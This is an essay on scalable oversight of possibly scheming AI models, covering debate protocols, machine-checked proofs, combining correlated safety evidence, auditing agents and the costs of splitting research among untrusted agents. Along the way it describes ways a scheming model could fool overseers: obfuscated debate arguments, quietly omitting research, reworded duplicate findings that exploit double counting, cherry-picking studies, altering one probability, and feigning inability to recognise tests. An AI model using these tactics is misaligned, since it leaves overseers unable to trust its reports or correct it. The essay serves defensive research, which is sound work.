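Unlimited computing power is a strong assumption because it means the opponent can always find the false step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found that the opponent often failed to find it.

They had already fixed several other problems. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate. This is easy with language models, since a lab can run another instance from the same point.

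Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so some step must be false, but neither can tell which. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that there are no such factors, picks a number N, and offers the subclaims that no factor is below N and that none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't say which without factoring RSA-2048, and so has to guess at every layer of the debate.

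In this example, the honest side could probably convince a judge that factoring is unusually hard and that failing to find the error therefore proves little. The physics arguments had no similar feature for the honest side to point to. Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument either rests on something true or depends on enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Since the debater never needs to know which subclaims are false, its behaviour doesn't reveal them.

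An honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one, because both may be long and may fail if any one of many steps is wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random would find the false step 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, the judge sees 20 correct steps, as with a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert can be rightly confident because of long experience, but the only argument a layperson could check may be long, fragile, and unlike the expert's actual reasons. In the same way, a model that has seen thousands of training runs might know that a set of deception tests is poor.

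### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job so that it no longer has to find the flaw. The defender becomes a "prover" and the opponent an "estimator":

1. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability of each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
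3. The prover picks one subclaim and breaks it down in turn, saying whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining point directly.

The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both sides know that exactly one of these claims is false. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false, which already implies that the conclusion is wrong. The prover can't earn much without knowing which range contains the factor, and it doesn't know. It will probably pick a range with no factor, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If it then divides that range in the same way, the error shrinks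 to 1 point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average without using vastly more computing power. The computing power the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

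For the honest prover's guarantee, it has to know the right answer to every subclaim, and the argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that scattered errors do little damage. Suppose that 20 of 30 tests support the claim that M reduces deception, and the conclusion follows the majority. It takes five wrong results among the 20 to remove that majority. If five of the 20 are wrong, chosen at random, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, one wrong step chosen at random breaks the chain. Each step then has only a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 20. The weakest-link rule also tends to reject such chains.

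If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to err, since the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. This leaves the original problem of telling them apart unsolved. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, praised the mathematics but didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her earlier work. She also thought it plausible that her honest debaters could have built more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence. This is sensible advice for anyone writing an argument for others to check, but whoever combines the lines of evidence has to judge whether they are independent.

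*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that is simpler and has stronger guarantees. The opponent can win by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. In the example with 30 tests, suppose the defender says that 20 support M but no more than 15 do. At least 5 of the 20 are then false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ per layer. With ρ = 4 and three layers, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 290 debates have a 99% chance. If each step had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 points.

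With this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The earlier protocol guaranteed only that a dishonest prover loses on average, to an estimator that may have to be tailored to that prover. But Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer queries if it only asks people for judgements, without using any structure in how they judge. For example, if 50 of 99 papers support a claim, an error in one of the 50 overturns it, and the opponent has no better option than to check them all.

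### Debate between real models

These guarantees describe what happens if both sides play well, and training may not teach them to. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debates about long passages of text. The smallest model's accuracy as estimator stayed around 60%, its reward as prover was roughly zero, and the larger models did little better. The subclaims often had little to do with the claim above them. Guan and Hou say that these results don't refute the protocol. They used small models and shallow trees, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments, because learning failed even without them.

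Simpler forms of debate have mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems, with a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge. In three pairings, debate worked better than letting one model argue its case unopposed. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the judge checked much less itself once a critic was present. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

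More rounds may still help when the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that letting the first model reply to its critic improved results with a deliberately weakened judge but not with the normal one. A less combative format may also suit weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

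Most of these experiments used models as judges, which may understate how much debate can help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found this difference, and also notes earlier work in which models trained through debate learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A lab that tests its judges with planted errors should therefore also measure how often a critique helps the judges.

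### Proofs that a computer can check

Wrongful rejections don't accumulate if the judge never rejects a sound step, and proof assistants almost never do. In Lean, the most widely used one for new mathematics, an author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program accepts a complete proof of any length and rejects one with a gap.

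*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) used machine-checked proofs to divide a large piece of mathematics among people who didn't have to trust one another. The mathematician Terence Tao started the project in 2024 to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, imply which others. Each ordered pair of laws was a separate question, for a total of 22,028,942. Volunteers and automated provers answered all of them, and Lean checked the answers. Each question was a nearly ideal subtask because checking its answer requires no judgement.

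AI systems now produce such proofs for famous problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, and the theorem rules out computing it with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. (Whether a proof like this helps anyone understand the problem is a separate question.)

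Someone who wants to rely on the Lean version can skip the proof, but they have to read the statement and its definitions, including what counts as a computation and which numbers it may use. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may be true for the wrong reason. A statement can also assume a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but useless.

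Experts make mistakes with definitions too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an early version of their main theorem was wrong because their definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. A proof assistant would have rejected the false theorem, but it couldn't have shown whether the arguments people actually make are stable in the corrected sense.

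In alignment research, the hard part is usually stating what to prove. Pfau says the best one could hope for is a proof that a model always meets a specification, such as writing only safe code, but that this seems hard to get. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "deceptive" that covers the cases people care about. In the running example, a worker could prove that a script checks every row of the training data, or that the code for the confidence intervals matches the formula, but not that the tests measure the right kind of deception.

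A dishonest worker could still hide a flaw in a formal statement, because a busy reader may not check its definitions. A person should therefore write the statement, or at least approve it line by line, before any worker starts on the proof.

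## Combining the pieces into one conclusion

A proof assistant also combines the pieces. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true, and nobody has to weigh anything. Evidence about how a model behaves doesn't combine this way. In the running example, someone has to reach one answer about M from a training run, a rebuild, scores on hidden tests, a capability check and an argument about what the tests measure, each uncertain for its own reasons.

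An overall safety assessment is the same problem on a larger scale. Bowkis and colleagues define it as a calibrated estimate of the probability that a lab's next model is not scheming, given all the evidence. If a lab's estimates are calibrated, about 5% of the models it gives a 5% chance of scheming will be scheming. The assessment could be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), a risk report, or one person's judgement. In the plan they examine, each model also does research on its successor, so a model that a lab wrongly clears will help produce the evidence about the next one.

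### How correct pieces give a wrong answer

Sometimes the combiner concludes more than a result supports. Suppose a lab has fixes for ten faults, and each fix lowers the model's instruction-following score by 5 points. A capability check like the one in the running example can't detect a loss that small, so the researchers who test each fix correctly report that they found none. If the lab applies all ten fixes and concludes that the model has lost nothing, it could be wrong by as much as 50 points. The lab can easily correct this mistake by testing the combined model.

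Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about errors that many pieces share. Each study's conclusion is uncertain, and those uncertainties are correlated for several reasons. The agents have the same weights and training data, and if developers trained them against the same reward model, the agents inherit its biases. Reviewers tend to miss the same things. The studies may also rely on the same method or the same theory of why models behave as they do. Combining the studies as if they were independent produces an overconfident conclusion, even if each study describes its own uncertainty correctly.

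Some of these links are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others involve three or more papers and don't show up between any two of them. Links can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns gradient hacking (influencing its own training), which would make every study that had treated gradient hacking as out of scope fail at once.

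An untrusted model could also mislead people without making any individual piece wrong. Pfau describes a model that gives a reasonable answer to every query but systematically hides a line of research it knows about. An acceptance test for each answer would not detect the omission.

Existing oversight methods mostly rely on the pieces being easy to recombine. In debate, for example, a judge settles the disputed step and the conclusion follows by deduction. But in a safety assessment, each piece returns a probability, and the combiner can't combine them correctly without knowing how they are related. Some pieces also remain matters of judgement, and if someone misjudges an experiment's relevance, the mistake carries over to every assessment that cites the experiment.

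### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose a lab runs ten studies of a new model. Each study passes a safe model 90% of the time and a scheming model 30% of the time, so a pass is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten passes favour safety by

3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Suppose the lab initially estimated a 20% chance that the model is scheming, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. The odds that it is safe are now about 236,000 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.0004%.

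Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 20% chance that this is false, in which case a scheming model behaves well during tests and passes each study 90% of the time, just like a safe one. The probability of ten passes is then

safe model: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

scheming model: 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.070

Ten passes therefore raise the odds of safety only about fivefold, from 4:1 to 20:1, which leaves a 4.8% chance that the model is scheming. That is more than 10,000 times the first answer, even though the test results are the same.

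More passes would hardly change this. A scheming model that passes all ten studies almost certainly does so because the assumption is false, and it would pass an eleventh about as easily as a safe model would. However many studies the lab runs, the evidence can't favour safety by more than 1 / 0.2, or 5 to 1, and three passes already reach 4.4 to 1. The lab would also see little sign of a problem in the results. Ten passes are somewhat more likely if the assumption is false, but they should raise the lab's estimate that it is false only from 20% to about 24%.

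| Evidence, with every study passed | How strongly it favours safety | Chance of scheming, from a prior of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent studies | 59,049 to 1 | 0.0004% |
| Ten studies, one shared assumption | 5 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Twenty studies, one shared assumption | 5 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Two groups of five, each with its own assumption | 24 to 1 | 1.0% |
| Ten studies, each with its own assumption | about 2,040 to 1 | 0.01% |
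| Ten studies, one shared assumption with a 5% chance of being false | 20 to 1 | 1.2% |
| Ten studies, one shared assumption with a 50% chance of being false | 2 to 1 | 11% |

(Except in the last two rows, each assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and separate assumptions fail independently.)

Ten more studies of the same kind do not reduce the risk. Basing half of the original ten on a different assumption cuts it to about a fifth, and testing the original assumption until only a 5% chance remains that it is false reduces the risk nearly as much. But the answer depends almost entirely on how likely the assumption is to be false. The ten studies provide very little evidence about that, so someone has to judge it, and experts may well disagree.

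### Who combines the results

A person is the obvious candidate to combine the results, since a person doesn't share the model's hidden aims and can answer for the decision. But people often combine overlapping evidence badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which someone treats their own evidence and an AI's as independent when they overlap, and cites several experiments in which people made this mistake. Such a person counts the overlapping part twice and gains less from the AI than they think. A lead researcher would make the same mistake if they read the ten studies and then treated an AI summary that agreed with them as independent evidence. A person also can't read everything if agents produce hundreds of papers.

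A fixed rule for combining results has no aims, and anyone can repeat its calculation. Chen and colleagues could combine benchmark scores using a geometric mean and a capability veto only because people had already decided which benchmarks should count. Chen and colleagues say their results on ten failures don't directly apply to overall alignment.

Safety cases face a probabilistic version of the weakest-step problem in long arguments. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried two rules for combining confidence on part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. One rule multiplies their probabilities. The other adds up the probabilities that each one fails and subtracts the total from 1. If each component is 95% certain, the first rule gives 70% and the second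 65%. To be 95% confident in all seven together, the lab would need about 99.3% confidence in each, which Barrett and colleagues consider extremely difficult to reach.

Multiplying assumes that the components are independent, and Barrett and colleagues point out that they may share a budget, a team and research insights. Here, though, the error usually makes the lab too cautious. If all seven components hold or fail together, confidence in the whole is 95%, not 70%. Shared errors are dangerous when many studies support the *same* claim, as in the ten-study example, because there the combiner mistakes repetition for corroboration. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the second rule too, but that rule is a valid lower bound without it. The chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances.)

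One could instead count all studies with a shared source as one study. In the ten-study example, the evidence then favours safety by 3 to 1, which leaves a 7.7% chance of scheming. This figure is a bit too cautious when the assumption has a 20% chance of being false and too optimistic when that chance is 50%, but in both cases it is far closer to the correct figure than the result of treating the studies as independent.

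*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well models weigh reports that may depend on each other. The models saw six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied how strongly reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports when their errors were independent, 1.7 with mild dependence, and 1 when they only repeated the source.

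When the prompt gave all the relevant probabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each matched the exact answer on at least 2,974 of 2,976 problems. Telling them to count each source once made them less accurate, because they followed the instruction and discarded real information. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, they matched the exact answer on 319 and 435 of 998 problems. The study counts an answer as a match only if it is within a tenth of a percentage point, so many of the misses may have been small. Strong models can do the arithmetic once someone gives them the dependence as numbers, but a real body of research doesn't come with those numbers.

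A weaker model that the lab trusts avoids the problem of hidden aims, but it may be easier to fool. In the same study, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three reports that merely repeated their source the weight of 2.9 independent ones. The count-once instruction nearly eliminated this error, but it made Haiku worse when the reports really were independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false statements about invented people. The model phi4 accepted a statement 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. A note pointing out the copying helped some models but made no significant difference to phi4. An untrusted worker could exploit this by submitting one finding several times. Rewording the finding each time could work better, since Gemini Pro accepted three differently worded reports more often than three copies.

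A model that can tell when two studies are related may still count them as separate evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. For each of three medical claims, the model saw two new papers and had to say which came from an independent trial, and it was right all ten times. But when a separate instance had to combine the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support all five times. On each of two later claims, telling the model to group papers by trial cut this error from four times in five to none. Five medical claims is a small sample, but the remedy takes little extra work. For alignment research, the lab could have the combiner group papers by training run, dataset and key assumption.

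Another instance of the untrusted model can read the whole body of work and probably understands it best, but it is likely to accept the same mistakes that the other instances make. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found across twelve models that a model adopts a wrong answer more readily if the answer resembles the model's own typical errors. In some logic tasks, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers that they had correctly rejected when checking them separately. This adds to the overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues measured. A scheming instance would only have to change one number. It could leave every study intact and set the chance that the shared assumption is false to 1% instead of 20%, which would reduce the estimated chance of scheming from 4.8% to 0.25%.

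Dividing the work therefore seems sensible. The untrusted model can look for links between studies, since a claim such as "studies 3 and 7 use the same training data" is easy to check. People then estimate how likely each shared assumption is to be false, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The untrusted model could leave out a link it noticed, so the lab should have other models and some people look for links too.

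### Pooling many audits

A model can sometimes combine results in a way that people can check afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that investigates a model for hidden problems. Anthropic tested it with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a secret goal and an auditor tries to find it. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internals. Working alone, it found the goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and used another agent to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

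This is a large gain, but it's less than the 43% or so (1 − 0.87⁴) that four runs would reach if they were independent and the outer agent always recognised a correct finding. Presumably the runs tended to miss the same findings, or the outer agent failed to recognise some correct ones.

Pooling suits this task because one good finding is enough. If an agent suspects that the model has been taught to recommend bottled water, anyone can check by asking the model suitable questions. The outer agent doesn't have to estimate how the investigations are related.

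An audit that finds nothing is much harder to use. Suppose the pooled agents would find a scheming model's hidden goal 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would then reduce the chance that the model is scheming from 20% to about 13%. Running the same audit again might barely help, since the agents may miss the goal again for the same reason.

Anthropic tested two other agents. One builds tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, and notes that implanted behaviours may not resemble real ones. It has since released AuditBench, a set of 56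 models with hidden behaviours, so researchers no longer have to depend on a single game.

A person can also pool the findings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person worked with an automated auditing agent to audit five models. Together they identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The researchers had trained the saboteurs to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, so the result is little evidence of how well this approach would work on a model that hides its aims.

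### Mapping dependencies in a belief network

For correlated evidence, Bowkis and colleagues point to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes a more rigorous way to build safety cases for engineered systems. One of its tools is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts affect which others, with a probability for every combination. In the ten-study example, one node would represent whether the model is scheming and another whether it can tell tests from real use. Both would have arrows to each study.

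The network makes the shared assumption visible, and software can then do the calculation, but the network needs many probabilities. With one shared assumption, each study needs a pass probability for four cases, because the model may or may not be scheming and the assumption may or may not hold. With three assumptions, each study has 16 cases, so ten studies need 160 probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting numbers on such judgements, and they say it is seldom credible that anyone could supply all the probabilities such a network needs. They also cite a review of 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments, five of them based on belief networks, which found that every one could give implausible results. (Their own use of the networks is more modest, because they apply them only to single steps and check the logic of the argument separately.)

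They do recommend changing the numbers to see which ones matter. In the ten-study example, the chance of scheming rises from 1.2% to 11% when doubt about the shared assumption rises from 5% to 50%, whereas doubling the number of studies has no visible effect. A lab can use this to decide what to work on for the next month, even if it doesn't believe any of the exact figures. I think this is the best use of a belief network here, but it covers only the links somebody has thought of.

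Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they use is

(P(pass | safe) − P(pass | scheming)) / (P(pass | safe) + P(pass | scheming))

For each of the ten studies, this is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5 if the assumption holds, and 0 if it doesn't. One example is a program that judges test results. Its developers validated it on the previous version of a system, which provides no evidence about requirements that have changed since. An honesty test that worked on last year's model has the same weakness if the new model is better at recognising tests.

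### Turning assumptions into claims

A lab can also write each shared assumption into the safety case as a claim that needs its own evidence. Pfau's team at the UK AI Security Institute does this in an example safety case for a model trained through debate. One claim is that honesty is the winning strategy whenever both debaters play as well as they can. Another is that training has brought the models to that level of play, which requires ruling out that a model avoided trying certain behaviours so that training couldn't reinforce them.

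In the ten-study example, "the model can't tell a test from real use" would become a claim of this kind instead of a sentence repeated in ten methods sections. Researchers could then test it directly, for instance by measuring whether the model can tell test transcripts from real ones. A scheming model might pretend that it can't, so the test would only reduce the doubt.

A stated assumption can also be hard to establish. Pfau says his team is still far from the results it needs on whether training has worked as intended. Because all the claims in such a case have to hold, the lab faces the 99.3% problem again, though it can at least see which claim is weakest.

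The list of assumptions may also be incomplete, so Bloomfield and Rushby require a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the list covers everything. Until that evidence is supplied, the gap stays visible in the argument. They also propose a countercase, in which another team argues that the system is not safe. That team needs only one strong objection, so it has good reason to look for an assumption that many studies share.

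### Relying on fewer studies

The fewer studies an assessment uses, the fewer links the combiner has to understand. A lab could therefore ask an agent to pick the ten most important papers from a hundred. Bowkis and colleagues object that the lab would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

Suppose a scheming model is tested in a hundred studies and passes 30% of them. A dishonest selector can show the lab ten of the passes and none of the failures. These ten results are no evidence of safety, because a selector could find ten passes for almost any model, safe or scheming. But if the lab treats them as ordinary independent results, it will conclude that they favour safety by 59,049 to 1. An honest selector can do similar damage if it prefers papers with clear, positive results.

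Bowkis and colleagues suggest compressing the research instead. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies that capture what the larger body of work found. To score them, a separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then check these few studies properly. This has an advantage over selection because the lab can set acceptance tests for the new experiments and have other instances repeat them.

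However, the score rewards the new studies for reproducing the old conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are right. If all ten original studies assume that the model can't recognise a test, a perfect compression will probably assume it too, and the chance of scheming is still 4.8%. A reader could notice the assumption more easily in one study than in ten, which helps, but less than correcting it would. The agent that makes the predictions might also guess the conclusions from its own training, so the lab should check how well it predicts them without reading the new studies.

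If a lab selects papers, it can limit the selector's influence by setting the criteria before the results arrive, or by drawing some papers at random. It can also have a second selector choose the ten studies that argue most strongly against safety. But the second selector can choose only from existing studies, so if an untrusted model has steered the research away from a question, as in Pfau's example, there will be no paper on it to choose.

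## What splitting costs in useful work

Most of the safeguards described so far make research slower or more expensive. Workers spend time reading instructions, other instances repeat finished work, and people check the results. Splitting can also make the research worse, because a worker that sees only one piece can't use what it would have learned from the others. Measuring the loss fairly requires giving a divided group and a single worker the same resources and comparing what they produce.

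### Ten minutes per programmer

In late 2018, Ought tried an extreme form of splitting in a relay of human programmers. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and shared notes to someone who had seen none of it. The problems were mathematical puzzles that need a short program, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that one of the programmers, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle.

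The 103 programmers began 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. People working alone would have solved 32 in that time, even if each problem took them 90 minutes. This comparison probably overstates the loss, because the players spread their time across many problems. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so many of the others had less than an hour of work. Ought's staff warned that they had not made a rigorous comparison and that players might do better with practice. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone on problems like these.

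The longest chain passed through 41 people and still had a one-line bug at the end. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. For other problems, the notes ran to ten pages, and one player recalled a few turns spent entirely on reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

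Suppose each new worker needs 6 minutes to read in. A ten-minute turn then leaves 4 minutes for work, so a problem that needs an hour of work takes 15 turns, or 150 minutes. With two-hour turns, the same 6 minutes wastes only 5% of the time. This favours longer pieces, while the need to check each piece favours shorter ones. (A planned split should also lose less than the relay did, since nobody in the relay chose the pieces beforehand and each player had to work out from the notes what to do.)

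### Would copies coordinate better than people?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the difficulty goes well beyond short turns. He argues that people are generally bad at splitting cognitive problems. A good split needs clean interfaces, where one worker can use another's result without knowing how it was produced. Such interfaces are scarce, and so are people who are good at coordinating others. He takes the troubles of existing organisations as evidence against schemes like iterated amplification, whose workers are usually imitations of people.

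Wei Dai, who called Ought's later results inconclusive, replied that this evidence may not apply to copies of one worker. Most economic explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests, but copies could share the same aims. Their labour would also be nearly free, so the group could use as many coordinators as it needed.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the company to succeed and didn't compete for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks the main difficulty is getting information, such as which contribution helped, and that shared aims don't provide it. He also expects persuasive mistakes to spread. A worker far down a large tree of tasks might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is convincing,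 each level may pass it on whether or not it is true, so in a very large tree the messages that reach the top would tend to be the most convincing ones.

Wei Dai seems right that experience with companies doesn't settle whether copies would do well, but doesn't claim that they would, and is sceptical of these schemes for other reasons too. The point is less reassuring when the workers are untrusted, because copies of a scheming model may share aims with one another and not with the lab. Acceptance tests do help with Wentworth's persuasive messages, since a worker that returns an urgent warning instead of the requested data file fails the test, but they help less when the output is itself an argument.

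### What agents lose when they work in isolation

Researchers can now measure whether copies of a model perform worse when kept apart. Chen and colleagues reran their system on sycophancy with one part removed at a time. Without the forum where the five agents read one another's results, the share of the safety gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access had no detectable effect.

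Taken at face value, each of the first two changes reduced progress by more than a quarter. But each figure comes from a single run, and the two comparisons start from different scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, for what appears to be the same complete system. If that 6-point difference is only variation between runs, such variation can be as large as the measured effect of removing the forum. Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

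How agents share findings may also matter. Wen and colleagues tried three arrangements. In one, agents searched a remote database by keyword. In another, they had a more flexible search tool but in practice still typed what amounted to keywords. The best arrangement copied every finding into each agent's own sandbox, where the agent could browse and come across relevant results it would not have known to search for. Relying on search is a problem when work is split, because a worker with a narrow brief can ask for missing information only if it suspects that the information exists.

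Wen and colleagues also compared agents with evolutionary search, which keeps and alters ideas based only on their scores. If a training run fails because its settings made it unstable, evolutionary search may discard the whole idea. An agent that reads the training logs can find the problem, correct the settings and try again. Like their finding that fixed workflows did worse than none, this is only an observation from development, but it suggests that passing on each subtask's logs and failed attempts along with its final score would be an easy precaution.

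A lab can let agents share freely while they search for a method and still get some independent evidence by giving the chosen method to fresh instances that have not seen the discussion.

### One agent against a team on the same budget

Most studies of agent teams measure the same loss, though they are not about safety. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from three companies. In one kind, isolated workers sent their answers to a final agent that joined them together. The others had a coordinator, discussion among the workers, or both. Teams and single agents had matching computing budgets.

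| Task | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all six, teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results varied greatly. Teams did better at financial analysis because its parts are separate. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third considers its operations. In the crafting tasks, each step depends on the last. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could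 already see, and a third to do the crafting, and it spent much of its budget on messages.

The isolated workers most closely match the splitting that control requires, and they had the lowest average success of any arrangement, 37.0% compared with 46.6% for single agents. The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in these teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, while failed tasks rose only 1.1- to 1.3-fold. The final agent joined the answers without comparing or checking them, so a lab that tests each piece might see a smaller drop in success.

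Kim, Gu and colleagues propose a rule of thumb, that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. The threshold comes from a fitted equation in which the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, which converts to about 45%. The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though, so the crossing point is quite uncertain.

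Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule on customer service in a preregistered study. One agent planned and talked to a simulated customer, a second operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team averaged 28 percentage points worse than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. When the researchers removed the team's budget limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

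Part of this loss came from a poor interface. The planning agent never saw descriptions of the tools that the other agent used, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but didn't run the full experiment with it, so their results may be too pessimistic about teams in general. The mistake is easy to repeat, so whoever writes a research subtask should know which tools and file formats the worker has.

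Other comparisons with equal inference budgets found smaller differences. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of three on simulated household tasks. The team succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often, which is well within chance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) found that one agent did as well as a team or better on questions that require several linked facts. Its explanation, from information theory, is that a message between agents can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and usually contains less. This argument is strongest when a single agent can hold everything relevant in its context and use it well, and a large research project may not fit.

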